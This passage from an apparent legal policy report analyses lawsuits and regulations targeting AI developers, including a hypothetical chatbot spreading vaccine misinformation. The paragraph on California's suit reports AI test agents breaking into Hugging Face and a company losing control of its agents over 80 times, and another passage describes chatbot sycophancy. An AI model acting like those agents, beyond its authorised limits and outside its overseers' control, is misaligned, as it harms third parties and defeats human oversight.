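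The factory comparison also explains why he refused to appoint a monitor. A pollution monitor measures known substances against a known limit. The monitor the state proposed, he wrote, would have decided what to measure, what level was acceptable, and even whether the factory should make something else. He preferred requirements that anyone could check, such as requiring that a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. He also ordered Meta to keep its data library open to researchers and to let university review boards, rather than Meta, decide which researchers qualify.

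### The appeal and the settlement with other states

Meta said it would appeal. If the company posts a bond, the five-year period for its obligations pauses during the appeal, so the order could last well beyond 2031. An appeals court could uphold the nuisance finding and still send the fund's amount back to the trial court for a clearer calculation.

Meta settled with a large group of other states less than three weeks after the judgment and about a week after opening arguments in their California trial. The settlement could cost Meta up to $17.1 billion (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). Meta also agreed to make major changes to Facebook and Instagram (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, 2026, *Meta’s Multistate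 Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*).

New Mexico sued on its own, and it is unclear whether the settlement affects its judgment. The state has since won a further $25 billion from Meta, but ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) explains that this was a consumer protection case over the misuse of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In a settlement, a company may agree to design changes that a judge would hesitate to order.

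### Whether courts should be doing this

Kendrick defends the modern use of public nuisance. She points out that it has long covered harmful products, such as unsound meat. She also argues that it fits ordinary tort law, in which someone who creates a risk has a duty to deal with it. For example, a driver whose lorry breaks down must warn other drivers even if the breakdown was nobody's fault. Finally, she sees public nuisance as useful when regulators have failed to protect the public and individual lawsuits do not work.

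Merrill objects that "unreasonable interference" tells people almost nothing about what the law forbids. He asks whether a shop that sells sugary drinks is a public nuisance because it contributes to obesity, or a phone maker because drivers look at their phones. Even the Restatement says that outside the traditional categories, and without a statute, a court acts "without an established and recognized standard". Merrill considers the duty to warn other drivers different because everyone already knows about it.

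He also thinks that judges should not decide what the public interest requires, because people disagree about it and elected legislatures exist to settle such disagreements. He reads the nuisance statutes that legislatures have passed as covering only the traditional nuisances and any others that lawmakers specifically name. On that reading, New Mexico's legislature would have had to declare addictive design a nuisance before Torrez could sue over it.

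The judgment against Meta partly meets these objections. The jury had already found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection statute, so Biedscheid did not have to rely only on his own view of what was unreasonable. He also left industry-wide rules to the legislature. But he still decided for himself that harm to teenagers' mental health amounted to a public nuisance. Meta also could hardly have predicted the size of the fund, since even the judgment does not show how he calculated it.

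Merrill's practical complaint is that since the tobacco settlements, governments have worked with private law firms that earn a share of what they win, which encourages suits against whoever can pay most. In the opioid crisis, they sued large companies rather than corrupt doctors, who had too little money to be worth suing, or regulators, who had legal immunity. Companies that fear unlimited liability may also stop selling useful products, such as painkillers for cancer patients.

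New Mexico did hire a private firm, Motley Rice, which had represented states against the tobacco industry. But Biedscheid's fund looks less like a windfall, because the state must spend it on set purposes and he reduced it to allow for other companies' contributions. Merrill's criticism applies better to the tobacco settlements, which let each state decide how to spend its share.

Kendrick's argument about regulatory failure depends partly on what happens after a lawsuit. Merrill accepts that lawsuits draw attention to a problem but doubts that they reliably lead to better regulation. Lawsuits against gun makers led Congress to pass a law in 2005 that blocked most such suits. Nora Freeman Engstrom and Robert Rabin, whom Merrill cites, argue, however, that the tobacco and opioid cases uncovered facts that built support for regulation. The Meta trial also made internal research public, which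 is valuable when the company holds most of the evidence about its own effects.

Like any fixed payment, the New Mexico fund gives Meta no incentive to reduce harm, because the company would owe the same $567 million even if it halved the harm its platforms cause. The orders about notifications and time limits give Meta a continuing reason to comply, because the state can return to court if it does not, but they do not reward the company for reducing harm in ways the orders do not list.

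## Testing a public nuisance claim against a model developer

No court appears to have decided whether false answers from an AI model can be a public nuisance. Two states and several private plaintiffs have sued AI companies for public nuisance over other harms, and their complaints show which public rights their lawyers think a court will accept.

### The claims filed so far

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asks the court to find that the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT are a public nuisance, which it defines as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". It names the public rights to health, safety and peace. The nuisance count lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline, but not false information.

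The nuisance count addresses false information indirectly, by incorporating earlier allegations that ChatGPT is unreliable. These include incorrect tax advice, advertisements that never mention mistakes, and court filings that cite cases ChatGPT invented. The complaint also says that chatbots make errors on about 45% of questions about world events, but this misreads the European broadcasters' audit, which found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers.

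California's suit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI concerns cyberattacks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the testing as a danger to everyone who relies on internet-connected computers, and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the alleged nuisance is the risk to critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices it challenges. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

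California alleges that agents attacked informational websites the public trusts, which is the part of its complaint closest to harm to the information environment. Hacking a reference site could corrupt what people read there, and a company could hardly defend the hack as free speech. California also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Readers who spend time checking chatbot answers bear a similar burden.

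Private plaintiffs have sued xAI because its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised fake images of real people. Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer, filed her suit in January 2026, according to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design*. Feiner's *Grok undressed the mother of one of Elon Musk's kids* reports that she accuses the company of creating a public nuisance. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes a proposed nationwide class action that also includes a nuisance claim. The fake images injure identifiable women, who have a better chance of showing a special injury than someone who has merely stopped trusting photographs.

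The rulings in the Grok cases have been about where and when courts will hear the cases. A New York judge refused to delay one suit's transfer to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). A California judge kept a proposed class action there, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did, and Boone says those cases concern dangerous advice, deception and harm to children. None of these suits appears to rest on a public right to reliable information.

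### Whether the public has a right to reliable information

Suppose a state sues Developer B, whose chatbot gave false answers to 32,000 of 400,000 questions in the invented example about vaccines. The state could argue that the information environment is like the Restatement's polluted stream, since nobody owns it, everybody uses it, and false claims spread through it, as bixonimania did.

B would reply that it gave each answer privately to one person. On that view, the 32,000 readers resemble the stream's individual landowners, whose losses do not add up to a public nuisance. In 2026 Maryland's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids on similar grounds. Andrews (2026), in *Public Nuisance & the First Amendment*, says that it declined to recognise a public right to be spared harm from products. (Andrews is general counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, which advocates for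 business.)

Lost trust is the harm that best fits the idea of a public right, because it also affects people who never asked B anything. But nobody can check the $8 million estimate of that harm against real behaviour. The $192,000 of damage from B's answers is easier to prove, though it looks more like a sum of private losses.

American law recognises a right to receive information, which protects people from government restrictions on what they may read or hear but does not entitle them to accurate information. A judge who created a right to reliable information would also have to decide who determines what is reliable.

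The state would do better to rely on public health, which the judge accepted in New Mexico's case against Meta. Even if B gave every answer in private, an unvaccinated child could still spread measles to families who have never used a chatbot.

Harm to courts and elections might support similar claims. The Florida Attorney General quotes an appellate judge who says that court filings involving AI misuse have increased over time. Court staff could record the hours they spend looking for cases that don't exist, and a state could count voters who missed an election because a chatbot gave them the wrong date. But false answers about history or celebrities would rarely interfere with any right that courts already recognise, so such a claim would not cover most misinformation.

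### What would make a developer's conduct unreasonable

Every chatbot makes errors, so a state has to show more than errors by B's chatbot. Florida's nuisance count alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT without reasonable care and failed to warn of known risks. The count also relies on the unlawful conduct alleged in the complaint's nine other counts, so it would be weaker if those counts failed.

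The best evidence against B would be that Developer A got only 3% of similar questions wrong, compared with B's 8%. Developers routinely measure their error rates, so B could hardly deny knowing that its rate was high. But B could know its error rate without knowing which answers were false. The case would be stronger if doctors had reported a specific false claim about the vaccine and B had left it uncorrected for months, or if B had tested a fix and released the model without it. Florida makes a similar allegation about GPT-4o, which it says Altman released without sufficient safety review.

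B would point to its 368,000 correct answers. Their value could outweigh the harm if the only alternative were no chatbot. The state could answer that A's record shows people can have a useful chatbot with fewer errors, if both companies' chatbots were asked equally difficult questions.

### Whether the developer caused the harm

To show that ChatGPT is dangerous, the Florida Attorney General cites a study in which AI misdiagnosed people as often as they misdiagnosed themselves. The study may show that OpenAI's advertising oversells the product, but it is poor evidence of causation, because the chatbot adds no errors if people do equally badly without it. Florida would need to show that people used ChatGPT instead of seeing a doctor, and that the advertising encouraged them to do so.

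The estimate of damage in the claim against B also depends on the baseline. Compared with search engines, which would have misled 4% of B's users, B caused 320 missed vaccinations, or $96,000 of damage. The state could support this estimate by randomly assigning people to read either B's answers or search results, then recording who got vaccinated.

B could also blame people who failed to check its answers. Florida's complaint lists fines of $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000 that courts imposed on lawyers who relied on cases that AI had invented, which suggests that judges see checking as the lawyer's job. A parent asking about measles has no such professional duty. B would also find it harder to blame parents if it had advertised its chatbot as a source of medical advice.

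### Whether the developer has control after release

The opioid manufacturer in Oklahoma and the paint makers in Rhode Island avoided liability partly because they no longer controlled their products. That defence is weak for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own systems. B generates each answer when the user asks, and can change the model before the next question.

B loses control of an answer when someone copies it into a leaflet. If a health app uses B's model, B can change the model or cut off access but may not control the app's instructions. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the paint makers.

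California's suit shows that a company can have legal control of a system without knowing what the system is doing. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. But the agents were running in OpenAI's research environment, where the company chose the safeguards and could stop the tests.

### What a court could order

No developer could obey an order against all false answers with current technology. Such an order would probably also be a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. Andrews cites two cases in which the Supreme Court rejected prior restraints even though a state had used the word "nuisance". *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) involved a scandalous newspaper, and *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980) involved the future showing of films. Some courts do forbid people to repeat a statement after a trial has found it defamatory, so a judge might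 ban one specific false claim about a vaccine.

A judge could instead order B to send corrections. The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" to prevent deception. In 2023, however, a federal appeals court blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A correction saying that vaccines do not cause autism would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge under this rule, but one about seed oils probably would not.

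| Possible order | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Give no false answers about the vaccine | It restrains speech in advance, and B could not fully comply |
| Correct false answers already given | The facts must be settled, and some readers will ignore the correction |
| Match A's 3% error rate | B could comply by refusing to answer |
| Publish independent audits | They reveal errors without necessarily reducing them |
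| Pay for vaccination outreach | The state must prove B's share of the need |
| Give up profits | This removes a reward but repairs nothing |

A repair plan also has to be worth its cost. Having nurses telephone all 32,000 people at $12 a call would cost $384,000, four times the extra damage B caused compared with search. A fund could spend less by contacting only parents whose children were still unvaccinated, but the state would need a lawful way to match chatbot accounts with health records.

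### False statements and the First Amendment

Even if the state proved every element, B could argue that the First Amendment protects its answers. Falsehood alone does not remove that protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours. The defendant, a member of a California water board, had been convicted for falsely saying he had won the Medal of Honor. Four of the six justices in the majority contrasted this law with laws against fraud and defamation, which punish falsehoods that cause a "legally cognizable harm". The other two wanted a less strict test but noted that laws against falsehood often require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims.

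Diffuse harm has no identifiable victims in that sense. A state could argue that an outbreak is specific enough, since it has dates, patients and bills, but it would have a much harder time arguing the same about lost trust. The justices also preferred to answer falsehood with more speech and suggested a public database of medal winners, a solution that works less well for private chats.

Courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers liable for honest mistakes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. But the court treated aeronautical charts differently because it saw them as similar to a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to produce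 its intended result might also be a product.

B would compare itself to the publisher, but Putnam did not write the mushroom book, while B's system did compose its answers. The state would compare the chatbot to a chart. That comparison works best for questions with definite answers that people act on directly. A chatbot that calculates the wrong dose of a medicine is much more like a faulty instrument than one that gives a poor account of a scientific debate.

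Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, in a Florida mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, Judge Anne Conway declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement by supporters of the suit, reports that the judge denied almost all the motions to dismiss. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. So even if B has no speech rights in its model's words, an order limiting those words might still violate the rights of readers.

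Decisions on deepfake laws suggest judges will look closely at the breadth of any rule against false AI content. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election content, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and he later struck it down. The law applied to some fakes likely to undermine confidence in an election result, which is a diffuse harm. A state claiming damage to public trust should expect a similar objection.

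Sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims, but laws against them face legal challenges too. xAI has sued to block a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the law is not narrowly tailored. The judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent.

Public nuisance has a further problem that deepfake statutes can avoid. Courts usually test for it by weighing the social costs of conduct against its benefits, and Andrews argues that the Constitution forbids them to judge speech that way. He cites a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to make the protection of speech depend on "an ad hoc balancing of relative social costs and benefits". He also thinks companies will say less if they cannot know in advance which statements a jury will find unreasonable. These objections are strong against liability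 for whatever a jury considers harmful misinformation, but weaker against a claim limited to a few settled medical facts, especially if the developer kept giving false answers after doctors had notified it.

### Suing over design or marketing instead

A state could try to avoid the speech problem by suing over how B built its chatbot, an approach several plaintiffs have used against social media companies. In February 2026 a federal judge in California let a Kentucky school district take Meta, ByteDance, Google and Snap to trial for negligence and public nuisance (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). According to MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026), the judge found evidence of defects that encourage compulsive use and are sufficiently independent of the platforms' content.

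That reasoning does not easily apply to false answers. Endless scrolling can keep a teenager awake whatever the videos contain, but B's vaccine answer does harm because of its content. The state would have no claim if the answer had been true, so its claim depends on that content even if it calls the error a design defect.

Some design choices lead to false answers on any subject. Florida's complaint criticises ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users. Researchers can test for this by asking the same question twice and hinting at the opposite belief the second time. If the answer changes to match the hint, the chatbot is responding to something other than the evidence. An expert can show this without deciding which answer is true.

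In the invented audit figures, the chatbot repeated false claims in response to 15% of neutral prompts and 25% of prompts from people who already believed them. If the two sets of prompts were otherwise alike, sycophancy would account for 10 of every 25 false answers to believers. A design claim could cover only those 10. The plaintiff would also need to prove separately that the answers were false and had affected public health.

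A state could also target B's failure to have its model search for sources or admit uncertainty. Such a rule would apply equally to every side of a debate, which would help the state. But Andrews argues that many features described as design are editorial judgments, and B would say the same about its model's tone and choice of sources. He accepts that editorial judgment differs from design that expresses nothing, but he doesn't say exactly where the line falls. New Mexico's judge was wary of ordering changes to features that affected how content appeared.

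A claim over B's marketing is safer, because even Andrews concedes that false or misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. The Florida Attorney General quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and says that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can reply that it warns users on the chatbot's screen that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A court would have to decide whether that warning corrects the impression the advertisements give.

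The marketing claim, however, covers less of the harm. Suppose that if B's advertising had been accurate, a quarter of the 320 people who missed their vaccination because of B would have checked the answer and been vaccinated. B's advertising then accounts for 80 missed vaccinations and $24,000 of damage, and the other $72,000 of damage would have happened anyway. An assessor could estimate that share by randomly showing people either B's advertisements or a more candid version and measuring how often they check the chatbot's answers.

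Courts may also suspect that a marketing claim is an attempt to regulate something else. In March 2026 Maryland's highest court dismissed local governments' claims that fossil fuel companies had deceived the public about climate change. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the majority held that state common law did not apply to the conduct, and that the nuisance claims would have failed even if it did. A dissenting judge, quoted in Center for Climate Integrity's *Maryland justices side with Big Oil’s “strawman” argument*, thought that the claims "sound in deception" and that the majority was only predicting what the evidence would show. If a state sued B over its advertising but demanded payment for every false answer, B could likewise argue that the suit was an attempt to regulate something other than advertising. The state should ask only for the part of the damage that the advertising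 caused.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. But the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When B's model composes a false answer, B appears to be at least partly responsible for creating it. The lawyer David Himelfarb says in the ABA Journal that technology companies' usual defense, that they only host content, "is falling apart."

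The point is not settled. Baldocchi observes that courts have usually limited liability for sexual deepfakes to the people who made them, because Section 230 protected the platforms offering the AI tools. B could argue that the user supplied the false claim in the question, or that the answer came from a website. The second argument would be fairly good if B's chatbot quoted the website word for word and named it, but much weaker if the model had combined several pages into a sentence that none of them contained.

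B could therefore be liable for an answer while the law protects a social network where a user later posts it. Any remedy would have to focus on what B can do, such as correcting the answer for its own users. A court could not hold B liable for every view the network added without evidence that B caused those views.

B's defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment are in tension. To use Section 230, B has to say that the words came from someone else, but to claim them as its own protected speech, it has to say that they reflect its choices. B can argue both in the alternative, but evidence that it carefully shaped its chatbot's answers would help its First Amendment defence and hurt its Section 230 defence. A plaintiff who defeats the Section 230 defence can still face the First Amendment defence. Andrews notes that when Massachusetts' highest court let nuisance claims against Meta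 proceed in 2026, it ruled only on Section 230.

### The claim with the best chance

The state should sue the developer of a hosted chatbot over false answers to a few medical questions with settled answers. It should rely on the public's right to health rather than ask a court to create a right to reliable information. The best defendant would be a developer whose chatbot errs much more often than a competitor's on the same questions, and who left specific errors in place after doctors reported them and advertised the chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice. The state could ask for corrections, independent audits, more candid advertising, and a fund limited to the developer's share of the harm.

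It should also check its own nuisance law first. Andrews lists Kansas, Montana, Ohio and Utah as states whose legislatures have narrowed the tort.

This claim is weakest in showing that the developer caused a significant interference with public health. In the example, B is responsible for 320 missed vaccinations in a region of 1.6 million households, and the $96,000 of damage is 6 cents per household. If vaccination fell by 0.8 points instead of 2, B would be responsible for 128 missed vaccinations. A judge might accept the whole calculation and still find the effect too small to be significant.

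The result depends heavily on where the 320 people live. If they were scattered among vaccinated neighbours, they might lead to about one extra case of measles. In communities where many people were already unvaccinated, there might be six cases, costing about $670,000 based on the average for the 2025 outbreaks. The state's best evidence would therefore be an actual outbreak, with records showing that many of the affected families had asked B's chatbot about the vaccine and received the same false answer.

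## Consumer protection, private lawsuits and regulatory duties

The main weakness of a nuisance claim against Developer B is the need to show significant harm to public health. Other kinds of law don't require this. Some penalize a company for misleading its customers or neglecting a duty, regardless of the total harm, and others compensate individuals for their own injuries.

| Mechanism | Must there be an identified victim? | What must be proved | Sanction | Used on a model developer? |
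|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | No | A misleading statement or an unfair practice | Penalty per violation, court orders | Yes, in suits by Florida and eight other states |
| Defamation | Yes | A false statement about the plaintiff, fault and usually harm | Damages | Yes, and OpenAI won the best-known case |
| Product liability | Yes | A defect that injured the plaintiff | Damages | Yes, mostly over deaths and mental health |
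| EU AI Act | No | Failure to assess and reduce systemic risks, or to mark AI content | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines for general-purpose models possible only since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Failure to assess and reduce a very large service's risks | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Only through platforms and search engines |
| US state transparency laws | No | A missing or false disclosure | Varies, up to $1 million per violation in California | Not over false answers, which they do not cover |

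### The state suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of falsely describing ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

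OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Its spokesperson, quoted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), said the company wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

State consumer protection laws generally forbid deceptive and unfair practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her. In many states an attorney general does not have to show that anyone believed the statement or lost money by it. A state could therefore win against B by comparing its advertisements with an audit of its chatbot, without finding any of the 32,000 people who got a false answer.

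"Trustworthy and reliable" is vague, and courts often treat vague praise as "puffery", which no sensible customer takes literally. An error rate is easier to disprove. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 checked summaries without one severe error. The Texas attorney general investigated, and in 2024 the company settled by agreeing to explain how it calculated such figures. A developer that never publishes an error rate runs less risk of this kind, although published error rates are what an assessor most needs.

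Unfairness claims can target the answers themselves. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Arizona brings five counts and alleges in one that it is unfair to offer "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice. More candid advertising would not cure that unfairness. But a practice is usually unfair only if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The Florida Attorney General pleads these points in nearly the same words. B could again cite its 368,000 correct answers, and the state would again need a baseline.

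Arkansas, like Florida and California, adds a public nuisance count. Kansas and Montana, whose legislatures have narrowed nuisance law, can still sue under consumer protection law. Kentucky had already sued a chatbot company under its own statute, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes that complaint as a template for other states.

Zweifel-Keegan thinks the eight states filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases. With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, and they could disagree about whether the same sentence is deceptive.

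### Penalties counted per violation

Idaho is asking for $5,000 per violation and Iowa for up to $40,000, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Nebraska wants $50,000 under a law on digital services used by minors. Arkansas is asking for $10,000, as Stan reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026), and Florida for up to the same amount, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The calculation needs no estimate of harm:

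*penalty = number of violations × amount per violation*

It does need a definition of a violation. Suppose B ran 40 different advertisements calling its chatbot a reliable source on vaccines, and 250,000 people saw at least one of them.

| What counts as one violation | Number | At $5,000 | At $10,000 | At $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each advertisement | 40 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
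| Each false answer | 32,000 | $160 million | $320 million | $1.28 billion |
| Each person who saw an advertisement | 250,000 | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |

B's false answers caused $192,000 of damage. The smallest penalty in the table happens to be close to that amount, and the largest is about 52,000 times as much.

Courts have had to decide how to count violations in other consumer protection cases. In 2020, a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. He counted about 275,000 deceptive communications, such as brochures, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court cut the total by about $42 million because the state had not proved what sales representatives said in conversation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury counted 75,000 violations.

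The amounts in the statutes are usually maximums. Judges can impose less, depending on how serious the conduct was and what the company can pay, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. An estimate of harm is useful again here, though mainly to the defendant. B could cite the $192,000 estimate to argue that a $320 million penalty is far out of proportion to the harm.

What counts as one violation also affects how the company responds. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC. If each advertisement is a violation, a company can end its violations by rewriting its advertisements, without correcting any answers. If each false answer is a violation, B saves $10,000 for every error it prevents, although the average error costs the public $6, so it would probably stop answering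 questions about vaccines.

### Defamation needs a person with a reputation

A person can sue for defamation over a false statement of fact that damages her reputation. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, lists what she must show: that the statement is false and defamatory, that someone else received it, that the defendant was at fault, and that she suffered damage.

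*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how hard this can be. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun rights group's lawsuit. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl checked the claim, found it false and never published it.

A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several grounds. The judge found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told him it could not open the document. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, since he identified no reasonable precaution that OpenAI had failed to take. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he could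 not. He admitted that he had suffered no loss.

The ruling gives weight to warnings, which cost a developer almost nothing, but readers who ignore them are still misled. The White & Case lawyers still advise companies that "disclaimers alone are insufficient", and they expect courts to treat a failure to correct an error after a complaint as evidence of recklessness. They found that by December 2025 most AI defamation cases had ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement.

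Plaintiffs have done somewhat better since. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, settled with Meta in 2025 and then sued Google over false statements by its AI tools. Google failed to get the case dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). To prove actual malice, Starbuck relies on statements a Google chatbot allegedly made about Google, a theory Calvert examines in *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026). Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because a model can generate false claims about Google as easily as about Starbuck.

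Lost business is easier to prove than malice. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, so it can calculate its loss.

A German court has held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, reasoning that the claims are Google's own words (Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026)). Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). If the ruling stands, a developer in Germany will find it harder to blame the websites its model summarised.

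None of this helps with B's answers, because they are false statements about a vaccine. The manufacturer might be able to sue if an answer named its brand, but it would recover lost sales, not the cost of an outbreak. Even if an answer made a false claim about a large group of people, such as all paediatricians, members of the group would usually have no case.

### Product liability needs an injury

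Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product injures someone. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax, according to the Florida Attorney General's description of a lawsuit by his parents. The alleged answer is plainly misinformation, and product liability law can address it because one person received it and died. Most suits of this kind concern suicide, delusions or violence. The group Tech Justice Law had already filed a dozen when it filed four more on the day the eight states sued, and California's courts are handling many of them together.

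Someone who skipped a vaccine after reading B's answer would have a much weaker case. In the earlier example, the chance that the false answer changed any one unvaccinated person's decision is about 6%. A parent whose child caught measles would also have to prove where the infection came from.

The EU's revised rules on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly include software, including AI systems. Claimants can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the claimant shows that this is likely.

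The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person does not use for work. It does not cover lost trust or the $15 that someone spent on useless glasses.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may not cover a chatbot's false answers. Its preamble says that information is not a product, and that the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a similar claim under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper's health column had mistakenly told people to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a bad skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. No ruling has settled whether a chatbot's answer is also information,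 as a developer would argue, or whether the defect is in the software that composed it, as the injured person would argue.

A separate directive lets European consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups. It covers the product liability rules, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. An organisation can get a court order to stop a practice without proving that any consumer lost money, so these orders suit diffuse harm better than compensation claims do. The organisation still has to show that the company broke one of the laws the directive covers.

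### Systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives model developers duties that do not depend on anyone being injured. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

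If a developer fails to do this, deliberately or through negligence, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, so an estimate of harm could affect the size of the fine.

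It is doubtful whether ordinary false answers count as a systemic risk. The Act's definition includes foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole, and its preamble mentions false content and disinformation. But the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. B's chatbot gives dangerous answers about vaccines because it is not capable enough. A smaller model might get more answers wrong yet fall below the threshold.

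The Commission's July 2025 code of practice sets out how developers can show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, for example through persuasion aimed at a large population. The persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested fit this definition much better than an unintended error about measles does. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, including those to public health and democratic processes, but each developer initially decides whether its own models' errors qualify.

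OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show that it complies in some other way.

The Act's most direct accuracy requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general chatbot that answers health questions is not normally one of these. Amendments in 2026 postponed this accuracy requirement and most of the other high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027.

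### Labels tell readers who wrote it

The AI Act's labelling rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers must mark AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video in a form that software can detect. The 2026 amendments gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to do so. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover.

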